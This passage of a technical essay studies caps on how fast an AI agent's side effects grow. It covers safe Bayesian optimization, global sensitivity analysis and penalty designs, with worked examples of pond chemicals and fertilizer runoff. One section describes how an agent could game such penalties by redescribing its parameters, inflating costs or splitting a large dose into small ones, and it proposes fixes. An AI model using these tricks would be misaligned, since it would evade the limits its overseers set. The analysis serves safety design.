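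Whether logarithms help depends on the side effect. For doses up to 100 kilograms, the slope of the pond's harm curve reaches 301. An agent that capped the ordinary slope at 301 could raise the dose from 10 kilograms only to 10.6 before measuring again, compared with 21.5 under the exponent cap. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes this as a typical problem with Lipschitz constants, because one chosen in advance for the worst case is usually so large that the safe region cannot expand.

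The fertilizer runoff is the opposite case. Above the threshold its slope is always 1, but its exponent at 10 kilograms of fertilizer is 10. Starting from the 1 kilogram of runoff at that dose, a slope limit of 1 gives a bound of 11 kilograms of runoff for 20 kilograms of fertilizer, which is exactly the actual amount. An exponent cap of 10 gives a bound of 1,024 kilograms, far more than the agent applied.

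### SafeOpt's guarantee and the criticism of it

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the user can set, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually finds a nearly optimal one among those it can reach. They also tried it on existing data for two tasks. The first was to recommend movies without suggesting any that a user would rate below average. For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi* and its first four suggestions were all safe, while an ordinary algorithm's fourth was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which that user had rated below average. The second task used records of electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe choice in either task.

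The proof requires the user to know both L and a bound on the RKHS norm, which roughly measures how large and how rugged f is compared with the functions the model expects. In their tests on artificial functions, Sui and colleagues estimated L from other random functions of the same kind, but someone with a real pond or patient has no such functions to use. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), a follow-up that separates exploring from optimizing, acknowledged that accurate Lipschitz constants may be hard to obtain in practice. It noted that users could drop L and rely on the model's confidence intervals, but the width of those intervals depends on the RKHS norm.

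Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what people did in practice. As far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretically correct width of the confidence intervals with a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations, which invalidates the guarantee. They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each function:

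| How the algorithm judged safety | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

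Guessing too low was dangerous, and guessing twice the true norm stopped the algorithm from exploring at all in two thirds of the runs. An exponent cap has the same trade-off. A cap of 2 for the pond underestimates the harm, while a needlessly high cap would keep the agent close to 10 kilograms.

Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, the alternative in the last row. It determines which settings are safe using only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement error, and uses the statistical model to choose which safe setting to try next. If the constant and the error limit are both correct, every test is guaranteed to be safe. Their proof also covers other limits on how fast f can fall with distance, and the algorithm can use other measures of distance, so an agent could run it with an exponent cap.

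However, LoSBO achieved its perfect record with a Lipschitz constant that the experimenters calculated from the true function and then raised by 10% as a precaution. No user could do this with an unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues ruled out estimating the constant by testing, because the tests would already have to be safe. An agent that tries larger and larger doses to find a valid exponent cap has the same problem.

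### Attempts to find the constant

Later work has tried to estimate the constants from data or avoid needing them. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) called the assumption of a known norm "highly unrealistic" and considered the Lipschitz constant about as hard to estimate. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses one of their highest norms as its estimate. It underestimated the true norm for only 2 of 200 artificial functions and tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe test. But its guarantee assumes that the norms of the real and random functions come from the same probability distribution, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledged nobody can know in practice.

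They also expected functions to be least smooth in the unsafe regions. Their example is a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999 it slowly settles, and with 1.0001 it moves away exponentially. Tests on the safe side would give little hint of this change. They therefore estimated smoothness separately in small regions around the settings already tested, which let the algorithm explore faster than a single worst-case estimate would.

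Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explained in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of exact measurements generally gives only a lower limit on a function's norm, because the function may be rougher between or beyond the tested points. Data alone cannot establish a cap on exponents for a similar reason. The steepest average exponent between tested doses can never exceed the highest exponent in that range, so exact tests can understate the cap but not overstate it. Wenzel and colleagues derived a better estimate of the norm from how quickly the lower limit levels off as they add points, but their method requires a sufficiently smooth function and safe, noise-free measurements, so it suits functions evaluated on a computer better than tests on a pond.

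The Lipschitz constant could also be derived from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits at once and used it to tune the steering of a self-driving test car, one lap at a time. The car stayed on the track and within its other limits. This is the most encouraging result for exponent caps, because it shows that people can sometimes choose a workable limit on growth before testing a real machine. But the engineers already had a safe initial controller and a simulation of the car, and they knew which quantities had to stay within limits.

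Rules of thumb remain common. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still found that most algorithms fix the width of their confidence intervals, so their guarantees mean little in practice. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports the same of most applications but adds that the resulting caution may still be useful. For users who need a Lipschitz constant, it suggests a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Either could be used to choose an exponent cap for the pond without harming any fish, but only if its model is accurate at large doses. A simulation that left out the cubic term would give an exponent of 1 at every dose.

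## Finding the parameters that matter with global sensitivity analysis

Calculating an exponent at one setting takes little compute in a simulation, but the exponent can be quite different at other settings. The pond chemical's exponent rises with the dose, and for the two chemicals that react with each other, each one's exponent grows with the amount of the other. Checking every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical, since ten parameters with only three values each have 59,049 combinations.

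Engineers have the same problem with computer models that have dozens of uncertain inputs, and they use sensitivity analysis to study how a model's output depends on those inputs. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes an older, local approach, which calculates how steeply the output changes with each input at a single setting, such as the average of each input. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have developed global methods, which vary all the inputs over their whole ranges. These methods could help a designer decide which of an agent's parameters need attention. There may be only a few, because a few inputs often account for most of the variation in a model's output.

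### Morris screening

Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, is a global method that needs relatively few model runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes it as a frequent first step before more computationally demanding analyses. The analyst divides each input's range into a few levels, picks a random setting and runs the model. The analyst then moves one input by a fixed step, runs the model again, and divides the change in the output by the step to get an elementary effect. This continues until every input has moved once, which takes d + 1 runs for d inputs. The analyst repeats the procedure from R random starting points, usually between 4 and 10, for a total of R(d + 1) runs.

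If the analyst first takes logarithms of the inputs and the output, each elementary effect is an average exponent. For the board, four runs are enough to find the exponents, which are 1 for width, 3 for thickness and −3 for length.

Two numbers summarize the effects of each input. The mean of their absolute values, μ*, measures how strongly the input affects the output. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how much the effect varies from one setting to another. The board has the same exponents at every setting, so σ is zero for all three dimensions. For the two reacting chemicals, σ is above zero, so the analyst should not rely on an exponent from one setting. The analyst cannot tell from σ whether the exponent changes with the input itself or with the other inputs.

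Iooss and Lemaître tried the method on a simplified model of a river and a dyke that protects an industrial site. The model has eight inputs, so five repetitions took 45 runs. Five inputs affected how far the water rose above the dyke, and their effects hardly varied. Four inputs strongly affected the cost of the dyke, but these effects varied by about as much as their average size. The river's width, the length of the stretch and the upstream water level did not noticeably affect either output, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed them at typical values for the rest of the study.

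Morris screening can miss narrow features. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) explain that its steps are comparable in size to an input's whole range, so it cannot correctly account for effects on a much smaller scale. It would miss a side effect that rises and falls between two levels of an input.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input. There are two main kinds:

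first-order index = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, E is an average and Var is a variance. For the first-order index, the analyst averages Y over all the other inputs at each value of xᵢ and calculates the variance of this average. For the total Sobol index, the analyst holds the other inputs fixed, calculates the variance that xᵢ causes, and averages this variance over many settings of the other inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) calls this the "expected remaining variance" when all the other inputs are known. The total index therefore includes effects that xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs.

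For example, suppose an acid or an alkali harms a pond if an agent adds either one alone, but the two neutralize each other. If the agent adds each independently with a probability of one half, the probability of harm is one half whether or not it adds the acid, and the same is true for the alkali. Both first-order indices are therefore 0. But if we know whether the agent added one chemical, the harm depends entirely on whether it added the other, so both total indices are 1. A designer who looked only at first-order indices would wrongly conclude that neither chemical mattered.

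The two total indices add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) explains that total indices count each interaction once for every input involved.

To estimate the indices, the analyst draws two random tables of N settings each. For each of the p inputs, the analyst copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second table. Running the model on all p + 2 tables takes N(p + 2) runs, which is the number *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) gives for estimating both indices for every input. Each row of a copy differs from the matching row of the first table in only one input. Half the average squared difference between the outputs of these matching rows, divided by the variance of Y, estimates that input's total index.

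According to Iooss and Lemaître, the method can take 10,000 runs to estimate one input's index to within 10%, though sometimes a tenth as many are enough if the samples are spread more evenly. With N = 10,000, the river model would need 100,000 runs, compared with 45 for Morris screening.

### Squared exponents as a substitute

Derivative-based measures average local slopes over the whole range of the inputs. The analyst picks random settings, calculates the slope of the output with respect to each input, squares it and takes the mean. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from canceling. If the analyst takes logarithms of the inputs and the output first, each slope is a scaling exponent α, so the measure is the mean squared exponent, mean(α²).

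This measure gives an upper limit on the total Sobol index of ln y:

total index ≤ C · mean(α²) / Var(ln y)

The constant C depends on how the analyst samples the input. Let L now be the input's log-range, ln(largest x / smallest x). If the analyst samples ln x uniformly, so that a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4, C = L²/π². *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the result from uniform and normal inputs to a much larger class of distributions.

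The limit comes from the Poincaré inequality, which applies to functions whose average over an interval is zero. The mean square of such a function is at most C times the mean square of its slope, because a function can't move far from its average without being steep somewhere. We apply it by holding every input except xᵢ fixed and subtracting from ln y its average over xᵢ. The result has an average of zero and a slope of α. Its mean square is the variance that xᵢ causes at this setting of the other inputs, so that variance is at most C times the mean of α² there. Averaging over all settings of the other inputs and dividing by Var(ln y) gives the formula.

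Suppose the analyst samples the width, thickness and length of a board of a given material independently over equal log-ranges, each of width L. An input with a constant exponent α then contributes α²L²/12 to the variance of ln y, and the total variance is the sum of these contributions. The squared exponents are 1, 9 and 9, so the total indices are 1/19, 9/19 and 9/19, or 0.053, 0.474 and 0.474. The formula gives upper limits of 0.064, 0.576 and 0.576, which are each 12/π², or about 1.22, times the true index.

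Capping an input's exponent also limits how much the input can contribute to the variance of ln y. Kucherenko and Iooss proved a result that, applied to logarithms, bounds this contribution at a²L²/12 for an input whose exponent never exceeds a in absolute value and whose log-range is L. The bound loosens if the agent can vary the input over a wider range.

The mean squared exponent can't replace a cap, because a cap has to hold at every setting. If the dose of the pond chemical varies from 1 to 100 kilograms, with ln x uniform, the mean squared exponent is about 4.6. Its square root is about 2.1, well below the exponent of 2.98 at 100 kilograms. An analyst choosing a cap should keep the individual exponents from the calculation and look at the largest, though the true maximum may be higher.

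Lamboni and colleagues tested the limits on an artificial function with 20 inputs, only ten of which mattered. Calculating the Sobol indices took 220,000 runs, and they repeated the calculation 20 times, for a total of 4.4 million. The derivatives took 210,000 runs, so most of the difference comes from the repetition. Software that calculates derivatives directly saves more computation. Kucherenko and Iooss report that the adjoint method, which works backward through a model's calculations, finds all the derivatives at one setting of the inputs with at most the computation of four to six runs, however many inputs there are.

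Some limits were close to the true indices, but others were far too high to be useful. The most influential input had an index of 0.192 and a limit of 0.230. Another had an index of 0.165 and a limit of 7.98, although no total index can exceed 1. Ranking the inputs by these limits would have put that input far ahead of the most influential one. Kucherenko and Iooss also warn that for highly nonlinear models, ranking inputs by derivatives can give very different results from ranking them by total index.

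A low limit is more informative than a high one. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) suggests treating an input as not influential if its limit is below, say, 5%. It also shows that the choice of scale matters, because converting a normally distributed input into a uniform one leaves its Sobol index unchanged but can make its derivative-based measure infinite.

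### Large exponents and large contributions

In the board example, the dimensions with the largest exponents also made the largest contributions, but only because all three had the same log-range. Suppose instead that thickness varies from 1 to 2 centimeters, length from 1 to 2 meters, and width from 2 to 32 centimeters. Width varies by a factor of 16 and the others by a factor of 2, so width's log-range is four times theirs. Its contribution is proportional to 1² × 4² = 16, compared with 3² × 1² = 9 for thickness.

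| Dimension | Exponent | Total index, equal log-ranges | Upper limit, equal log-ranges | Total index, width's log-range four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.471 |
| Thickness | 3 | 0.474 | 0.576 | 0.265 |
| Length | −3 | 0.474 | 0.576 | 0.265 |

The widest board is 16 times as stiff as the narrowest, while the thickest is only 8 times as stiff as the thinnest. A cap of 1 on the scaling exponent would forbid the agent to change the thickness but allow it to change the width, which has the larger effect.

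The river model is more realistic. In its formula for the height of the water, the flow rate has an exponent of 0.6 and the river's width has an exponent of −0.6. Yet Morris screening found that the flow rate was influential and the width was not. Increasing the flow rate across its range, from 500 to 3,000 cubic meters per second, almost triples the height of the water. The width ranges only from 295 to 305 meters, which changes the height by 2%.

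That result is reasonable for a river whose width is uncertain by only a few meters, but it would be dangerous to rely on it for an agent that can build embankments. According to the formula, halving the width would make the water 52% higher, but an analysis that sampled widths from 295 to 305 meters would not show this. A low index justifies leaving a parameter uncapped only if the agent must also stay within the sampled range.

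The exponent determines how fast a side effect grows when the agent changes a parameter, while the total index measures how much of its variation comes from that parameter over a chosen range.

### The main directions of the exponents

An agent may change several parameters together, and some combinations have much larger effects than others. Active subspaces, the technique that Constantine and colleagues applied to pipe flow, can identify the combinations with the largest effects. *Dimension reduction in MHD power generation models* (Glaws, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) explains the method. The analyst calculates the gradient, the list of all the slopes, at many random settings, then multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to make a square matrix and averages these matrices. The eigenvectors of the average matrix are the main directions, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared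 slope along its direction.

When the parameters and the outcome are measured on log scales, each gradient is a list of scaling exponents. The diagonal of the average matrix contains their mean squares, which are the derivative-based measures, and the other entries are the mean products of the exponents of different parameters. For the board, every gradient is (1, 3, −3), so there is only one main direction, with eigenvalue 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. Widening the board by 0.1%, thickening it by 0.3% and shortening it by 0.3% follows this direction and makes it about 1.9% stiffer. Making it 1% thicker and 1% longer is a change at right angles to this direction, so the stiffness stays the same.

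As a rule of thumb, Glaws and colleagues suggest computing between 2 and 10 times k·ln m gradients, where m is the number of inputs and k is the number of directions the analyst wants to find. Finding three directions among ten inputs would take between 14 and 69 gradients. The estimated directions are more reliable when the eigenvalues of the directions the analyst keeps are well separated from those of the rest.

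Dimensional analysis limits how many directions there can be. Constantine and colleagues proved that if a physical law has m inputs whose units involve k base units, its output depends on at most m − k + 1 weighted sums of the logarithms of the inputs. This follows from the Buckingham Pi theorem, by which the law can be written as a product of powers of the inputs times a function of m − k dimensionless groups. Taking logarithms turns that product and each group into a weighted sum with fixed weights. The list of exponents at any setting must therefore be a weighted sum of the same m − k + 1 lists of weights, even if the exponents vary between settings.

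Pipe flow can have at most three directions, and turbulent flow has all three. Glaws and colleagues studied generators that use electrically conducting fluids. Their models have seven inputs and four base units, so the units alone limit the number of directions to four. Simulation is still necessary to find which of these directions matter most.

An analysis of main directions could show which combined changes are most dangerous when each parameter has its own cap. However, it finds the directions that are steepest on average, so it may miss one that is steep only in a small part of the range.

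### Tighter limits from derivatives

Recent work has made the bounds computed from derivatives more accurate by weighting each slope according to where it occurs in the input's range. A steep stretch in the middle of the range adds more to the output's variance than an equally steep stretch near one end, because it separates many low outputs from many high ones instead of separating a few outputs from the rest. For an input that varies uniformly from a to b, the usual weight is (x − a)(b − x)/2, which is largest in the middle and zero at both ends.

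Kucherenko and Iooss had already listed this weighted limit in 2014. It is exact when the output is linear in the input, and a power law is linear in logarithms. For the board, it therefore gives the true indices of 0.053, 0.474 and 0.474, instead of values 22% too high. *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) gives weights for more distributions, including some whose extreme values are too common for the ordinary inequality to apply. It also gives a way to fit the weights to data by first estimating each input's average effect.

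They tested these weights on the river model with only 150 samples. For the most influential inputs, the limits were close to the true indices, except for the effect of the dyke's height on its cost. A taller dyke reduces the cost of flooding but costs more to build, so the average cost first falls and then rises with height. The guarantee for the fitted weights holds only if the average effect always rises or always falls. A side effect that is smallest at a moderate dose would cause the same problem.

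*Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues, 2025) uses derivatives to estimate the Sobol indices themselves. The method approximates the model by a sum of standard functions whose derivatives are also convenient to work with, fits the sum to the model's outputs and derivatives, and calculates the indices from the squared coefficients. This gave accurate indices for the river model from limited data. The method requires independent inputs and a model whose derivatives are available everywhere.

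Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, relaxed the requirement of independence so that inputs may depend on one another within a group, as long as the groups are independent. With samples of only 80 settings of the river model, the weighted limits were better than the ordinary ones for every group and both outputs under one common model of dependence. However, the limit for the dyke's effect on cost through its height was still poor. Under a second model of dependence, the limits for flow rate and riverbed roughness were also poor. Each index describes a whole group, so a designer would still have to find out which parameter in the group needs a cap.

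### What the methods require

Most of these methods assume that the inputs vary independently, but an agent that makes longer boards will probably make them thicker too. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs are dependent, a Sobol index no longer gives the percentage of variance due to an input. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) proposes indices that stay between 0 and 1 even when inputs are correlated, and that reflect more about the output's distribution than just its variance. Dependence doesn't change the exponent at a given setting, only how common that setting is and so how much its exponent counts in the average.

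Someone also has to choose the inputs' ranges and probabilities before the analysis begins. This is reasonable when the inputs are uncertain but measurable facts about a river. But an agent chooses its own parameters, and it may later choose values that were rare or absent in the sample.

A global sensitivity analysis can require thousands of runs, which are feasible on a computer but not on a real pond. It therefore usually examines a model of the side effect, and more runs can't make up for anything the model leaves out.

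Variance-based analysis can also miss a rare catastrophe. Suppose a side effect grows in proportion to one parameter, which varies by a factor of ten. A second parameter has no effect over 99.99% of its range, but multiplies the side effect by 1,000 in the last 0.01%. If the analysis uses the logarithm of the side effect, the second parameter's total index is only about 1%, so it would be screened out by a 5% threshold. Without the logarithm, its index is above 99%, but a sample of 10,000 settings has a 37% chance of missing the jump.

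Derivatives don't help with this parameter. As with the blown fuse, every exponent the analyst calculates is zero. The upper limit is also zero, but it is invalid because the Poincaré inequality does not apply to functions that jump. Reliability-oriented methods measure each input's effect on the probability of a failure rather than its effect on the overall variance. They suit this kind of danger better, but the analyst has to define the failure in advance and find enough examples of it.

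## Building a penalty from exponents, and how it can be gamed

Lopez proposed an upper limit on the exponent but did not say how to enforce it. A designer could forbid any action above the limit or subtract a penalty for steep side effects. The penalty could depend on the exponent alone or also on the size of the effect:

hard cap: allow x only if α ≤ c at every value from x₀ to x

excess penalty: λ · max(α − 1, 0)

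combined penalty: λ · y · max(α − 1, 0)

Here c is the exponent cap, x₀ is the value of x in the reference action, and λ is the penalty's weight. The excess exponent, max(α − 1, 0), is zero unless the side effect is superlinear, meaning that doubling x more than doubles y.

### Three designs on one pond

For the pond chemical, whose harm is x + 0.01x³, the designs give these results (with λ = 1):

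| Dose (kg) | Harm | Exponent | Hard cap of 2 | Excess penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | allows | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.00 | allows | 1.00 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 2.60 | forbids | 1.60 | 160 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 2.98 | forbids | 1.98 | 20,000 |

Suppose the agent earns one point per kilogram and has 100 kilograms available, but the hard cap stops it at 10. To enforce the cap, the designer needs the exponent at every dose up to the planned one, but doesn't need a weight or an exchange rate between harm and reward. The cap also forbids 11 kilograms even when that dose would save a town's drinking water, just as a ban on irreversible changes would forbid making an omelette.

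A hard cap on the exponent can also forbid trivial side effects. In the fertilizer example, where the first 9 kilograms stay in the soil, a dose of 9.1 kilograms causes only 0.1 kilograms of runoff, but the exponent there is 91. If the designer checks only the planned dose instead of the whole range, the cap forbids 10 kilograms but allows 18 or more, because the exponent has fallen to 2 by 18 kilograms.

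The excess penalty needs only a weight, λ, and the exponent at the planned dose, but it performs worst of the three. For the pond chemical, it never exceeds 2λ, however large the dose. With λ = 10, the agent scores 1.3 points at 3 kilograms, 0 at 10 kilograms and 80 at 100 kilograms, so it applies all 100 kilograms it has. No value of λ makes it choose a moderate dose such as 10 kilograms. It applies all 100 kilograms when λ is below about 50, and about half a kilogram when λ is higher.

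This happens because the penalty is nearly flat at large doses. The last 80 kilograms add 10,000 units of harm but only 0.38λ to the penalty. The article *low impact* describes an extreme case, a penalty on the number of variables an agent affects. Every action has some tiny effect on everything in its future, so all actions incur the maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer influences the agent's choice. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem with the measure that penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. It gave an agent no reason to take a slightly longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good.

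The excess penalty also discourages the wrong actions. The penalty for the 0.1 kilograms of fertilizer runoff would be 90λ, about 45 times the penalty for putting 100 kilograms of the chemical in the pond.

The combined penalty does better on the pond. Since y·α equals x·(dy/dx), the penalty for a superlinear effect is λ times

x · (dy/dx) − y

which is the dose multiplied by the harm per extra kilogram, minus the actual harm. For the pond chemical this comes to 0.02x³. A weight of 1/6 makes the agent choose 10 kilograms, and the dose responds gradually to the weight, halving when λ is four times as large.

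For the fertilizer, however, the same expression equals 9 at every dose above the threshold. The penalty is therefore 9λ for any amount of runoff. It may prevent a useful dose just above the threshold, but it gives an agent that has already crossed the threshold no reason to stop adding more.

All three designs also ignore the second pond chemical, which causes a harm of 1,000,000x, because its exponent is 1. A penalty of λ·y, on the harm itself, would rule it out. With the same weight of 1/6, this penalty would also limit the agent to 12.9 kilograms of the first chemical. The combined penalty already requires a prediction of y, so multiplying that prediction by the exponent may add little benefit.

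The best reason to include the exponent in the penalty is that a high exponent magnifies errors in the dose, as it does errors in the thickness of a board. An agent with imprecise equipment should therefore receive a larger penalty for effects with high exponents, in addition to a penalty for the harm itself.

### Choosing a convenient parameter

Suppose the agent describes its dose by z = x³ instead of x, the number of kilograms. Since ln z = 3 ln x, every exponent falls to a third of what it was. In terms of z, the harm is z^(1/3) + 0.01z, whose exponent is below 1 at every dose. The hard cap of 2 now allows the agent to use all 100 kilograms, and the other two penalties are zero, even though the pond and the chemical haven't changed.

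The bound on harm still holds, but it is far weaker. A cap of 2 on the exponent for z is equivalent to a cap of 6 on the exponent for x. If a reference dose of 10 kilograms causes a harm of 20, the cap guarantees only that 20 kilograms will cause a harm of at most 20 × 2⁶ = 1,280.

A reviewer might notice this trick, because nobody measures chemicals in cubic kilograms. Other choices of parameter look natural. If fatal crashes grow as the fourth power of speed, they grow as the square of kinetic energy. The heat from a chemical reactor has an exponent of 3 in the vessel's length and 1 in its volume. An honest engineer could choose either parameter in each example, but a cap of 2 on the exponent would allow the reactor only if the engineer chose volume.

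One repair is for the designer to specify a list of physical quantities in advance, such as mass and speed. Any units will do, but the designer must also specify where zero is. If the agent counts only the fertilizer above the 9-kilogram threshold, the runoff has an exponent of 1 instead of 10 at a dose of 10 kilograms. Similarly, if a reaction doubles its rate between 10°C and 20°C, the average exponent is 1 in degrees Celsius but about 20 in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.

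If an action parameter can reasonably be described in several ways, the designer could calculate the exponent for each and use the highest. The list of descriptions has to be short and fixed, though, because describing the dose by its cube root triples every exponent, and higher roots increase the exponents without limit.

Another fix is to measure how the side effect grows with a common resource the action uses, such as money, energy or time. If the action's cost in money has exponent β in x, the side effect has exponent α/β in money. Describing the dose by z instead of x divides α and β by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Using a common resource also makes unlike actions comparable, since a designer could set one cap for ponds, roads and emails on how fast the side effect grows with money.

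The designer then has to decide which costs to count. Suppose the chemical costs $1 per kilogram and the agent hires a boat for $50. At 10 kilograms it has spent $60, and a 1% larger dose raises that total by only a sixth of a percent. The exponent in money is therefore 12 if the designer counts the boat and 2 if the designer counts only the chemical.

The agent could also waste money on purpose. If it accepts prices that make the total bill grow as the cube of the dose, the exponent falls to a third again. The designer could prevent this by using the lowest cost at which the agent could have obtained each dose, but somebody would have to estimate that cost independently.

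The choice of resource also matters. If a hundred drones each drop 1 kilogram at the same moment, they take no longer than one drone, so growth per minute is undefined, but they use a hundred times as much energy. Email uses almost no money, energy or time per recipient, so all three are poor measures for it.

### Splitting a large action into small ones

An agent that may not add 100 kilograms at once could add 1 kilogram a hundred times. If the chemical doesn't break down, the pond ends up with 100 kilograms and a harm of 10,100. But suppose the designer applies the cap to each dose separately, using the harm which that dose adds. With 99 kilograms already in the pond, a further dose of s kilograms adds

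295.03s + 2.97s² + 0.01s³

For s = 1, the added harm is 298, almost 300 times the harm from the first dose. The added harm's exponent in s is only about 1.01, so it passes easily.

The same thing happens with any smooth, rising curve, because a short enough stretch is almost straight. The harm added by a small enough step is then nearly proportional to the size of the step, so the exponent is near 1. The agent can bring the exponent as close to 1 as it likes by taking smaller steps.

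The combined penalty has this loophole too. With λ = 1, it is 20,000 for a single dose of 100 kilograms, but it totals only about 150 for a hundred doses of 1 kilogram and about 15 for a thousand doses of 100 grams. A plain penalty on added harm avoids this, because the added harm always sums to 10,100 however the agent divides the dose.

The fix is to apply the cap to cumulative harm as a function of cumulative dose. The exponent then reaches 2 after ten doses of 1 kilogram, and the agent has to stop there, as it would with a single large dose.

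To keep a running total, someone must know which actions accumulate. If half of the chemical breaks down between doses of 1 kilogram, the pond never holds more than 2 kilograms, and the agent could keep dosing indefinitely. If only 1% breaks down, a hundred doses leave about 63 kilograms in the water. Two different chemicals might also accumulate in the same fish, and two agents might treat the same pond without knowing about each other.

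Splitting is harmless, and even helpful, when the parts don't accumulate. If the agent puts 1 kilogram into each of a hundred separate ponds, the total harm is 101 instead of 10,100. A running total that counted only kilograms would stop the agent after ten ponds, even though the harm is proportional to the number of ponds.

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) give an example from finance in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorized positions and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. The sale pushed prices down, and the bank lost €6.4 billion before offsetting gains. Taleb and colleagues argued that ten sales of $7 billion each, spread over several weeks or months, would have lost the bank far less. This assumes that the market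 recovers between sales, just as treating ponds as separate assumes that no water flows between them.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, made a more general argument about small shocks. Close to 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 occur every day without doing any damage. If harm were proportional to the size of a shock, the many small ones would already have destroyed whatever they hit, so anything still standing must suffer disproportionately more from large shocks. This argument is reasonable for buildings and coffee cups facing familiar shocks, but it doesn't apply to a pond that has never held this chemical.

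Environmental law has a similar loophole. European Union rules required an environmental assessment for high-voltage power lines more than 15 kilometers long. One case concerned a line that crossed a border, with less than 15 kilometers on one side. According to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, developers cannot avoid the rules by splitting up projects whose combined effects are likely to be significant.

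Hawkins, in *case law when two developments constitute a single project*, describes an English dispute over a relief road and a related housing development. The Court of Appeal held that a cumulative effect did not by itself make the two a single project, but that the assessment of each had to include the cumulative effects. A designer could apply the same rule to agents. The agent would not have to decide whether its hundredth dose belongs to the same action as the first, but its assessment of that dose would have to include the 99 kilograms already in the pond.

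Someone must still choose how far back to count. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018) always defines the response to a dose over a set period. For the pond, that period should be at least as long as the chemical persists, and the agent may not know how long that is when it starts.

### The convexity test for fragility

The nearest existing tool to an exponent cap is a convexity test that Taleb adapted from methods for finding hidden risks in options trading. A curve is convex where it bends upward, so that each further step adds more than the last. The test compares the harm at the planned value x with the average harm at two values on either side of it:

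H = [f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)] / 2 − f(x)

Here f is the harm and Δ is the size of the variation. If H is positive, a change of Δ in the bad direction adds more harm than the same change in the good direction removes. Taleb calls this fragility. Taleb and Douady also used a ratio, dividing the average by f(x) and comparing the result with 1. On the pond, with Δ set to half the dose, both versions show fragility throughout:

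| Dose (kg) | Harm at the dose | Average harm at 50% less and 50% more | H | Ratio | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 20 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 100 | 160 | 60 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 17,600 | 7,500 | 1.74 | 2.98 |

If an inaccurate pump delivers 5 or 15 kilograms with equal probability when the agent orders 10, the expected harm is 27.5, and H is the 7.5 that comes from the inaccuracy.

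The ratio and the exponent rise together here. For a pure power law with a positive exponent, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is above 1. Neither changes if a model overstates every harm by the same factor. Taleb and colleagues compared this to measuring a child with a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing.

Both methods also flag an example from Taleb and Douady, in which a government plans for 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so H is 112.5 billion. The average exponent is 8.3 between 8% and 9%, and 9.6 between 9% and 10%.

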